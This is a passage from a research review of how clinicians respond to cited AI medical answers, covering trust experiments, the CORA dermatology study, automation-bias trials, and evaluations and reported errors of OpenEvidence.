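Tools can change the model's answer as well as the evidence. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it found guidance against giving adenosine to people with asthma and recommended verapamil instead, which was correct. A physician who knew about the risk would prefer verapamil whether or not they could see the search.

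Yan and colleagues also looked for misplaced trust. They counted an incorrect answer that a physician ranked first as over-reliance, and a correct answer with a low rank as aversion to the algorithm. Over-reliance still occurred when physicians could see the tools and evidence. These definitions are rather crude because physicians had to rank one answer first in every case. When all three answers were wrong, the top-ranked one counted as over-reliance even if the physician would never have acted on it. A correct answer could also count as aversion if it ranked last among three correct answers.

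### Citations chosen at random

To isolate the effect of citations, researchers have to vary the citations and keep the answers the same. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) did this with 303 members of the public. Each participant asked a chatbot built on ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Participants were randomly assigned to receive answers with zero, one or five citations. The source of the citations was also randomized. Some participants got the top results of a web search for the answer's text. Others got links that the system had found for earlier participants' questions, so a person who asked about the distance to the moon might see a link about cooking.

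People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one. The same chatbot wrote the answers for every group, so differences in accuracy don't explain the extra trust.

Participants checked citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Each citation appeared as a number, and checking it meant holding the mouse over the number to see a web address, which a participant could do without reading any of the source.

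People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues suggest that people check answers they already distrust. Seeing an unhelpful address in a citation could also reduce trust. The analysis accounted for whether the citations were random, but participants rated their trust only once per answer, so it cannot establish whether they doubted an answer before checking its citations.

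Clinicians might well do better, because they know the subject, they have more at stake, and many clinical tools show them a passage instead of a bare citation number. A cardiologist would notice at once if a citation led to a paragraph on skin infections, but clinical tools seldom fail so obviously. An extract from a trial of a different statin from the one in the claim looks far more relevant than a random link, so it should win at least as much trust from a reader who does not open it.

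### When higher trust is an improvement

More trust in AI advice helps patients only if trust rises for correct advice and not for wrong advice. An overall trust score cannot measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and 800 are right. The table shows two ways the share that clinicians trust could rise from 26.9% to 66.5%, the change Adams and colleagues reported. The split between right and wrong recommendations is invented.

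| | Right recommendations trusted (of 800) | Wrong recommendations trusted (of 200) | Total trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the evidence display | 215 | 54 | 269 |
| With a display that makes all advice more convincing | 532 | 133 | 665 |
| With a display that helps clinicians tell right from wrong | 640 | 25 | 665 |

Both displays would produce the same main result. But compared with no display, clinicians would trust more than twice as many wrong recommendations with the first display and fewer than half as many with the second.

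A reasonable defence of the first display is that distrust can also harm patients. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning about a drug can do as much harm as one who follows a bad suggestion, and the physicians who gave up on Verma and colleagues' summaries over a small error lost the accurate parts as well. Without any display, the clinicians in the example doubt 585 correct recommendations. The first display leads them to trust 317 more correct recommendations and 79 more wrong ones, a ratio of about four to one. If they act on what they trust, patients benefit overall as long as following a wrong recommendation does less than four times as much harm as following a correct one does good.

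This reply is strongest for very accurate tools. If 95% of the recommendations were right, there would be 19 right ones for each wrong one, but at ChatGPT's 50% in the urology trial there would be only one. The reply also assumes that every right recommendation a doctor trusts does some good. Often the doctor would have made the same decision without it, so the benefit is small. A wrong recommendation that replaces a sound plan can do serious harm, and in cancer treatment that harm could easily exceed four times the typical benefit.

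The second display is better on both counts, but a trial can show this only if it includes wrong advice and reports those results separately. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reported physicians' decisions separately for right and wrong advice. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt right advice but also less likely to resist wrong advice.

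## What clinicians decide when AI advice is right or wrong

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to record what a clinician would decide alone, show advice that is sometimes wrong, and see whether the decision changes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), using advice with evidence excerpts.

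### The CORA experiment

Chanda and colleagues built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a RAG tool that answers questions about skin disease. In the experiment, it searched 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. A language model checked whether the retrieved passages were enough and, if not, searched again, up to three times in all. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, then answered from the ten best passages and listed the ones it had used. The researchers chose a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, although stronger ones exist.

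The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and all worked in dermatology. Twenty had at least ten years of experience after residency. All 46 answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, for 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer with the excerpts it cited, and the physician marked whether each excerpt supported the answer. Physicians were instructed to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, and the physicians received no feedback.

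Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA alone did better than the physicians who used it. The published counts imply that its answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

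The researchers used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often physicians kept their original answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

An ideal user would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. Both measures leave out questions that the physician and the AI both got right or both got wrong, because following the AI on those questions doesn't change whether the answer is correct.

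Across all questions, physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%), so they were not simply deferring. Results differed by perceived support, which the researchers counted as present if the physician had marked at least one excerpt as supporting CORA's answer.

| | With perceived support | Without perceived support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
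| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians believed an excerpt supported CORA's answer, they gave up a wrong answer for CORA's right one 77% of the time, and gave up a right answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. CORA was wrong in so few cases that chance could explain the difference. Whether CORA was right seems to have made little difference to what physicians did once they believed its answer was supported. When they didn't believe this, they were far more cautious and missed two-thirds of the corrections CORA offered.

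Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 harmful reversals, and 15 of those 17 involved perceived support. In the other six, CORA had given the same correct answer as the physician, who then changed it to a wrong one. A misclick, second thoughts or a confusing excerpt might explain those six.

### How much perceived support reveals

Physicians had some reason to be swayed by the excerpts, since perceived support was a sign that CORA was right. In 219 decisions, the physician and CORA disagreed and exactly one of them was right. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with perceived support (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without it (67%).

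The same counts show how other ways of using CORA would have worked out in those 219 disagreements.

| What the physician does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original answer | 48 (22%) |
| Decides as the physicians in the study did | 141 (64%) |
| Switches only when an excerpt seems to support CORA | 146 (67%) |
| Always follows CORA | 171 (78%) |

Always following CORA gives the highest score, because CORA was usually right when it and the physicians disagreed. It would have corrected 61 more wrong answers than the physicians did, but lost 31 right answers that they kept. This is a net benefit only if the harm of losing a right answer is less than about twice the benefit of gaining one. An exam counts every error equally, but losing a correct diagnosis of skin cancer may harm a patient much more than getting the wrong cream for a rash. The benefit also depends on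 CORA being more accurate than the physicians, which a clinic could not assume for an unfamiliar kind of question.

Many wrong answers also look supported to physicians. Three physicians rated the excerpts for each of 192 questions, and an answer counted as supported if at least two of them saw support. By that rule, 80.2% of the answers were supported. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which counted as supported.

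A doctor who doubted every answer that lacked support would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but would also have doubted 25 of the 168 right ones. This check is useful, but it misses almost half of the errors. Physicians' satisfaction with answers may be an even poorer guide, since *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that it did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality.

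A source can support an answer that is wrong. The Task Force's 2016 recommendation supports an out-of-date claim about aspirin, and a guideline excerpt could likewise support an answer that an exam key counts as wrong. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. They believe physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for passages that established the answer, which probably did happen in many cases.

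### Limits of the study

The largest uncertainty is whether physicians' ratings of the excerpts influenced their decisions or followed from them. Physicians rated the excerpts after seeing CORA's answer, and the study did not assign them to see good or bad evidence. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the excerpts generously, and one who was sure of the original answer may have read them strictly. The researchers put a reminder above every rating that support and correctness are separate, but physicians may still have confused the two.

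The numbers for wrong advice are also small. The uncertainty range for resistance to wrong advice is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The ranges do not overlap, so a difference probably exists, but its size is unclear. If three of the 15 physicians who reversed their decisions had resisted instead, resistance with perceived support would have been 48% rather than 35%.

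Some features of the test made checking easier than it would be in clinical practice. Physicians had to rate every excerpt, whereas the members of the public in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations for only about one answer in ten. Software that had no access to CORA's chosen answer highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. The researchers also used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. A clinician who asks about something the sources barely cover may see weaker excerpts and more wrong answers.

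The display omitted the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text alone. In a real tool, a respected name might make a weak excerpt more convincing, and a publication date might show that an excerpt is old. Physicians also saw no system-generated labels of "supported" or "not supported", so the results do not show how such labels would have affected their decisions.

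Every physician saw CORA's answer with citations, so the gain of 11.8 percentage points may come from the answer, the excerpts or a second look at the question. A small test in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* suggests that excerpts can help by themselves. One radiologist answered 104 questions, then answered them again with passages retrieved by software but no AI answer. The score rose from 53 to 71. Seeing the questions a second time may also have helped, and one person's results may not apply to others.

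### An experiment that varies the advice and the evidence separately

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to settle the question of cause. Researchers would prepare right and wrong recommendations and show each with a supporting excerpt, an excerpt that only matches its topic, a contradicting excerpt, or no excerpt. The earlier aspirin example shows what the eight combinations in this factorial design could look like.

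| Evidence shown | Right advice: "The Task Force advises against starting aspirin at 62" | Wrong advice: "The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the advice | 2022 recommendation | 2016 recommendation |
| Matches the topic only | Passage on dosage | Passage on dosage |
| Contradicts the advice | 2016 recommendation | 2022 recommendation |
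| None | No excerpt | No excerpt |

If physicians followed wrong advice more often with the passage on dosage than with no excerpt, the mere presence of a citation would be swaying them. If a contradicting excerpt persuaded them as well as a supporting one, they would not be reading closely. If only the 2016 recommendation misled them, they would be reading the excerpts carefully but would need to know that newer advice exists.

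Such an experiment would also give more precise estimates. With 46 physicians answering 16 questions each, there would be 92 decisions for every combination. If physicians were right alone as often as in the CORA study, about 65 decisions for each kind of evidence would test whether they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. The CORA study had only 23 such decisions with perceived support and 25 without. Half of the advice would be wrong, though, and physicians might notice and become more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is wrong one time in eight.

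The design does not include a machine-generated label for whether the evidence supports a claim, though researchers could add one by showing the same excerpts with and without it. No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians such a label and measured their decisions about diagnosis or treatment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the closest trial, but its traffic light rated how accurate an answer was likely to be, not whether evidence supported it.

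*CARE* (2026) describes software that flags possible omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, and the researchers measured the share of known omissions identified during the review. With the software on, an omission counted as identified if the software had flagged it, even if the clinician had not marked it. The clinicians independently highlighted 52.2% of the omissions that the software flagged. The researchers did not score the final edited summaries, so it is unknown whether the flags improved them.

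### Flawed advice without citations

Other experiments have measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice shown without sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

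Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second's. Only half of the second group's cases contained a planted error, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average effect.

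Part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than errors misleading the other. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone and also missed it after reading bad advice adds to the gap without having changed a correct decision. The CORA study avoids this problem because it recorded each physician's unaided answer. The trial does show that an error in the advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had it.

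### Explanations that misled laypeople but not physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports experiments in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI model. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

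The 623 laypeople had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. A written explanation made its advice more persuasive whether or not the advice was right.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

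The explanation still raised average accuracy more than the prediction alone did, because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, adding the explanation would be better than showing the prediction alone only if the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. On average, accuracy rose by 17.7 points when the prediction came with a written explanation and by 25.8 points when it came alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that this difference was not statistically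 significant.

Orson Xu, the lead author, attributes the physicians' resilience to how they use an explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu describing a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their own training. This may well be true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. If they were no better at the cases the AI got wrong than at the rest, its errors could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most about 11 points. The laypeople's accuracy could have fallen much further, since they were right 69.7% of the time without AI.

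Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as an explanation for deference by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. They classed a participant as "deferential" if that person was right only on cases where the AI was right. Someone who simply performs poorly can also meet this definition. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong. It is therefore less surprising that "deferential" participants were also less accurate before they saw any advice. The comparison with students still suggests that expertise helps, but the measure probably exaggerates its effect.

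### Nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found much less resistance. Their 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel, read 21 short cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

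The clinicians accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of the 680 right ones (84%). Overall, they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66% of decisions, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting everything. They trusted wrong recommendations less, by an average of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them.

Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case. They accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and the group without a time limit accepted 49.5%. Time pressure therefore seems a poor explanation for accepting wrong advice, although the groups also saw different cases. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions in the timed group as rejections. Leaving them out raises the overall acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 51.7%.

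The researchers did not record what participants would have decided without the AI, so the study cannot show how often its advice led them to abandon a right answer. Many nurses also do not usually diagnose patients or choose treatment, and the researchers did not intend to test that skill.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The studies did not measure the same thing, which explains part of the disagreement.

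| Study | Clinicians | What came with the AI's answer | Own answer first? | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Evidence excerpts | Yes | Gave up 17 of 48 right answers |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 AI-trained physicians | ChatGPT's reasoning, without a source display | Not required | Reasoning scores 14 points lower than with good advice |
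| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Confidence score, with or without an explanation | For about half | Almost no change from a very low starting accuracy |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | A recommendation | No | Accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations |

The nurses' 50% is not comparable to the 35% of right answers that dermatology physicians gave up (17 of 48), because some nurses who accepted a wrong recommendation would have been wrong anyway. In the CORA study, these physicians ended with a wrong answer in 61 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (66%), but in 44 of those 61 they had been wrong before they saw its answer.

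Expertise also probably limits the harm from wrong advice, but much of the harm remains. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers' accuracy had more room to fall than that of the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, and it fell by nearly half.

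*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Two found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Ten examined how expertise affected clinicians' responses to advice in general. Five of these found that experts agreed with the AI less often, and five found no clear pattern. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of how reliable they considered the AI or how they felt about it.

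The type of task is another possible explanation. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier study, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and relied little on AI. A dermatologist can check a suggestion against the image, while a nurse with a short written case has little to check it against. But the radiologists could see the mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions, so having the original image is not enough to protect against them.

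Timing may matter more. In the CORA study, the dermatology physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while the nurses saw the case and the recommendation together. Xu and colleagues tested the order directly and, among physicians who received written explanations, classed 19 percentage points more as deferential when the AI's suggestion came first. Their measure of deference has the weakness described above, and final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. Still, Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that physicians became more deferential when they saw the recommendation first, particularly if it came with a written explanation.

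What appears beside the AI's answer can also change how often clinicians follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work on 20 cases alone or with one of three forms of AI advice. The advice gave a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

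| Form of advice | Share of wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. For the ranked list, the researchers counted a match with the top diagnosis as agreement. Clinicians agreed with wrong advice far more often when they saw this list, although a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall results, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI.

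The form of the advice may not be the only cause, because the AI made different errors in each condition. Its top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the ranked list, five with the single diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists working alone might also have made some of the additional errors.

Explanations had mixed effects in Jackson and colleagues' review too. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. Written explanations did have one benefit for Xu and colleagues' physicians, whose confidence correlated more closely with their accuracy (0.49) than it did without AI (0.08).

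Unlike all these cues, an evidence excerpt comes from outside the model. A step-by-step explanation can be entirely wrong, while a guideline passage is usually sound even when the answer beside it is wrong. A careful reader can check the answer against the passage, but the passage may also make a wrong answer harder to doubt. The dermatology physicians' behaviour fits both possibilities, since they resisted wrong answers far more often when they thought the excerpts were inadequate.

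## Reports from tools in everyday use

In everyday use, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows beforehand which of a tool's answers are wrong, and an error may never be detected. The evidence therefore comes from counts of questions asked, errors that someone happened to notice, expert ratings and surveys.

Much of the reporting on tools in everyday use concerns OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) report in *OpenEvidence* that the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls the product a search engine rather than an "answer engine" because every query returns sources. By that description, the written answer is a way into the literature, and much depends on whether clinicians read the sources.

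### Who asks, and about what

Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of clinicians' use of such a tool in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the study covered 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265.

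*OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and 13.9% were about diagnosis. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so their reliability in choosing a treatment or dose remains largely unknown. Most of the decision experiments described earlier also focus on diagnosis. Treatment claims tend to contain more details that an excerpt must support, such as the drug, dose and patient group.

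Early-career physicians used the tool most. Those within ten years of graduation used it 2.54 times as much as expected from their share of the workforce, and residents and fellows used it 1.84 times as much. These physicians have had less time to learn to recognize a normal dose or a doubtful study.

About 90% of users return from one month to the next, so clinicians evidently find the tool useful. But they would also return to a tool that gave convincing answers that were sometimes wrong, if they rarely noticed the errors. The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether patients did better.

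Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Those ties matter less for a count of questions than they would for a judgment of accuracy. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains that a language model sorted the questions by purpose and topic, so the topic shares depend partly on how the model drew the boundaries between categories.

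### Questions outside the clinician's own field

Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, depending on the specialty. This matters because an excerpt contains only part of what a reader needs to judge it. A cardiologist who reads a line about statins knows the usual doses, the main trials and roughly when the guidelines last changed. A psychiatrist can compare the same line with the claim word by word, but may not know that the dose is unusual, that the trial tested a different statin, or that newer advice exists.

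In the CORA experiment, even physicians answering questions in their own field often gave up a right answer when an excerpt seemed to support a wrong one. Physicians from other specialties would have had fewer right answers to give up, but they would probably have been worse at noticing when an excerpt was on the same topic as a claim but didn't support it.

The range may exaggerate how unfamiliar the questions were. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors treat heart attacks, overdoses and broken bones. If the sorting model filed a question about chest pain under cardiology, it would count as out of field for an emergency physician, even though emergency physicians routinely see chest pain. Reference works are also meant for looking up unfamiliar topics, and a doctor who consults a cited answer may well do better than one who relies on a vague memory from medical school.

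In the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports OpenEvidence's view that doctors start with questions they can already answer, use the responses to decide how far to trust the tool, and then branch out. Nadler, of OpenEvidence, argues that doctors' training enables them to "calibrate the accuracy of these systems".

That is a sensible way to test a tool, but the result may apply only to the kind of question tested. The deployed system that Caruzzo and colleagues measured used evidence about the wrong drug or disease more often when the drug was recently approved. A doctor who had tested that system on familiar, older drugs would have trusted its answers about new ones too much.

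Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* describes another error that is hard to notice from outside a field. When a few new trials overturn an established treatment, the older papers still outnumber them, so a search that ranks papers only by similarity to the question may return mostly outdated support. This could have happened with stents for stable angina (chest pain on exertion) in the years after COURAGE, a trial that challenged their routine use.

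The essay advises clinicians to be suspicious if all the citations are old, or if the answer sounds certain about a topic they know experts dispute. Any reader can check the citations' dates in the provenance line, but the second warning sign helps only readers who already know about the dispute.

A reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence about this weakness. It replied that its search gives weight to recent publications and study design, and that it points out disagreements in the literature. Those would be the right remedies, but a model's description of its own software is also a generated claim, and the reader's comment includes no source for it.

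In an editorial published with the *JAMA* study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn against treating a citation as validation. In Jeannot's summary, a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. A support check addresses the first problem, but judging whether the source applies requires someone who knows both the patient and the field. The out-of-field figures suggest that the person asking often doesn't know the field.

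### Two errors about drug treatment

Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison documented errors in OpenEvidence's answers about drugs in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* in 2026. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two examples. The tool made errors in dosing a heart medication, including recommending a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply.

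A dangerous dose can get into a cited answer in several ways, and the gap between claim and source differs in each. Di Bello and Angioni (2026) name some of these failures in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*. "False synthesis" means the source states one thing and the model states another. In a "retrieval error", the system retrieves a source that is wrong, outdated or only apparently relevant. "Defective chunking" leaves the model with an incomplete fragment of a document. The table applies these terms, and "unsupported addition" from Zhang and colleagues' audit, to a dose that is too high.

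| What the cited source contains | Type of gap | Likely support status | Where a reader could find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower dose | False synthesis | Contradicted | In the excerpt |
| The drug, but no dose | Unsupported addition | Partially supported | In the excerpt, by noticing that the dose is missing |
| The same dose, but for another condition or formulation | Retrieval error | Fully supported, if the excerpt omits the condition or formulation | In the full source |
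| The same dose, with a reduction for kidney disease in the next paragraph | Defective chunking | Fully supported | In the full source |

A reader can tell which row applies only from the wording of the source cited for the heart drug. This matters for display design because an excerpt beside the claim would expose the first two errors but could make the last two more convincing.

The miscarriage error is easier to classify. The research did not fit the question, which makes this a retrieval error. If the study concerned a different treatment or group of patients, it is also wrong-entity evidence. For example, doctors use the drug misoprostol to manage a miscarriage and, at much smaller doses, to induce labour. A sentence that accurately summarized a labour trial would pass a support check but still be dangerous as an answer about miscarriage. The university also refers to "misread research".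 If the tool also misstated the study's findings, its claim would fail the support check.

*Article of Interest* (2026), a post by WHSLA, a Wisconsin association of health librarians, notes that earlier research on OpenEvidence had largely overlooked mistakes in how the tool summarizes sources. Checking that a cited paper exists and comes from a good journal would not catch these mistakes, and EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the research, could also miss them.

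Drug information is especially prone to such errors. Di Bello and Angioni point to similar drug names, doses that vary with age or kidney function, and tables that software reads badly. Warnings may also be spread across several sections of a label, and a model that misses the "not" in "not recommended" reverses the advice. They also argue that a professional interface with citations makes physicians less vigilant than they would be with a general chatbot. Their opinion piece does not test this, but Ding and colleagues' experiment with random citations suggests a similar effect in the general public.

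Pharmacy Times (2026) lists the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, among OpenEvidence's partners. These names may add to the effect, but the CORA experiment could not measure this because the researchers hid the names of their sources.

The Wisconsin study shows that such errors happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose the questions. Individual examples are also hard to interpret because the tool answers so many questions. If only one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, the tool would still have given about 27,000 such answers during the period of the *JAMA* study, so critics could find examples whether the tool was excellent or poor.

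Ratings of ordinary searches are more favourable. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and produced 80 evaluations. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the score for argument and evidence was lower, at 75%. The raters also wrote the study, and common conditions are probably among the easiest for a search tool. Drug doses in unusual situations, which a pharmacist would check for problems, may be much harder.

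### Expert comparisons with general models

Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at NYU Langone Health published the first in *Nature Medicine*. Palmer reports that they also tested UpToDate Expert AI, and that both clinical tools scored below models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on all three sets of questions.

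OpenEvidence objected publicly, and three days after publication it approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues released results in which physicians preferred OpenEvidence.

| | *Nature Medicine* evaluation | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 conversation-based questions from OpenAI, and 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to an in-house chatbot | More than 600 questions from OpenEvidence users |
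| Source of the real questions | The researchers' own institution | OpenEvidence |
| Length of the real questions | Mostly short | Far longer |
| Result | General models ahead on all three sets | OpenEvidence ahead of three general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and verifiability |

OpenEvidence mainly objected to the first study because models may have seen the published test questions and answers during training. Nadler said that OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, added that the conversation-based questions were graded by language models, which tend to favour answers that resemble their own.

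Both objections are reasonable for the public tests, but contamination cannot explain the result on the 100 unpublished NYU questions, where OpenEvidence scored about the same as Google's AI-generated search results. OpenEvidence objected to that set too, because the researchers had not explained clearly how they selected the questions and because NYU was developing its own clinical model.

A similar objection applies to the second study, since OpenEvidence supplied the questions. Even a fair sample would come from people who already use the tool, and they may have learned to ask the long, detailed questions it handles well. Feng suggested that the choice of questions and the method of evaluation might explain the opposing results. If so, both results could be correct for the kind of question each study used.

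Neither comparison can show whether citations make an answer better, because the products also differ in their underlying models, sources and writing style. The *Nature Medicine* result does show that access to curated medical literature does not guarantee a better answer. In Feng and colleagues' study, a tool built around references could be expected to score higher on source quality and verifiability. Its higher accuracy rating is more interesting, but if the physicians could see the references, these may have made the answers seem more accurate, as may have happened with UroBot's previews.

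Wang and colleagues tested a single model with and without sources. Their test is more informative here because the model's answers became more accurate but less well supported.

In July 2026, the research network ARISE published results from a third comparison, NOHARM, which measured potential harm. Its questions came from real requests for specialist advice. According to Palmer, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant.

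This is the best evidence of the three that clinical tools can be safer. But the most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation, and a doctor could check every citation in such an answer and find nothing wrong.

These results also date quickly. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company introduced three new models in September, so clinicians may now be using different models from the ones researchers tested. The perfect score was on MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. Two months earlier, Nadler had told Palmer that researchers who wanted access to OpenEvidence should not use multiple-choice benchmarks. His objection was sound, and it also applies to the company's own score, because a model can answer every question correctly and still attach the wrong passage to a claim.

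### How much AI text clinicians check

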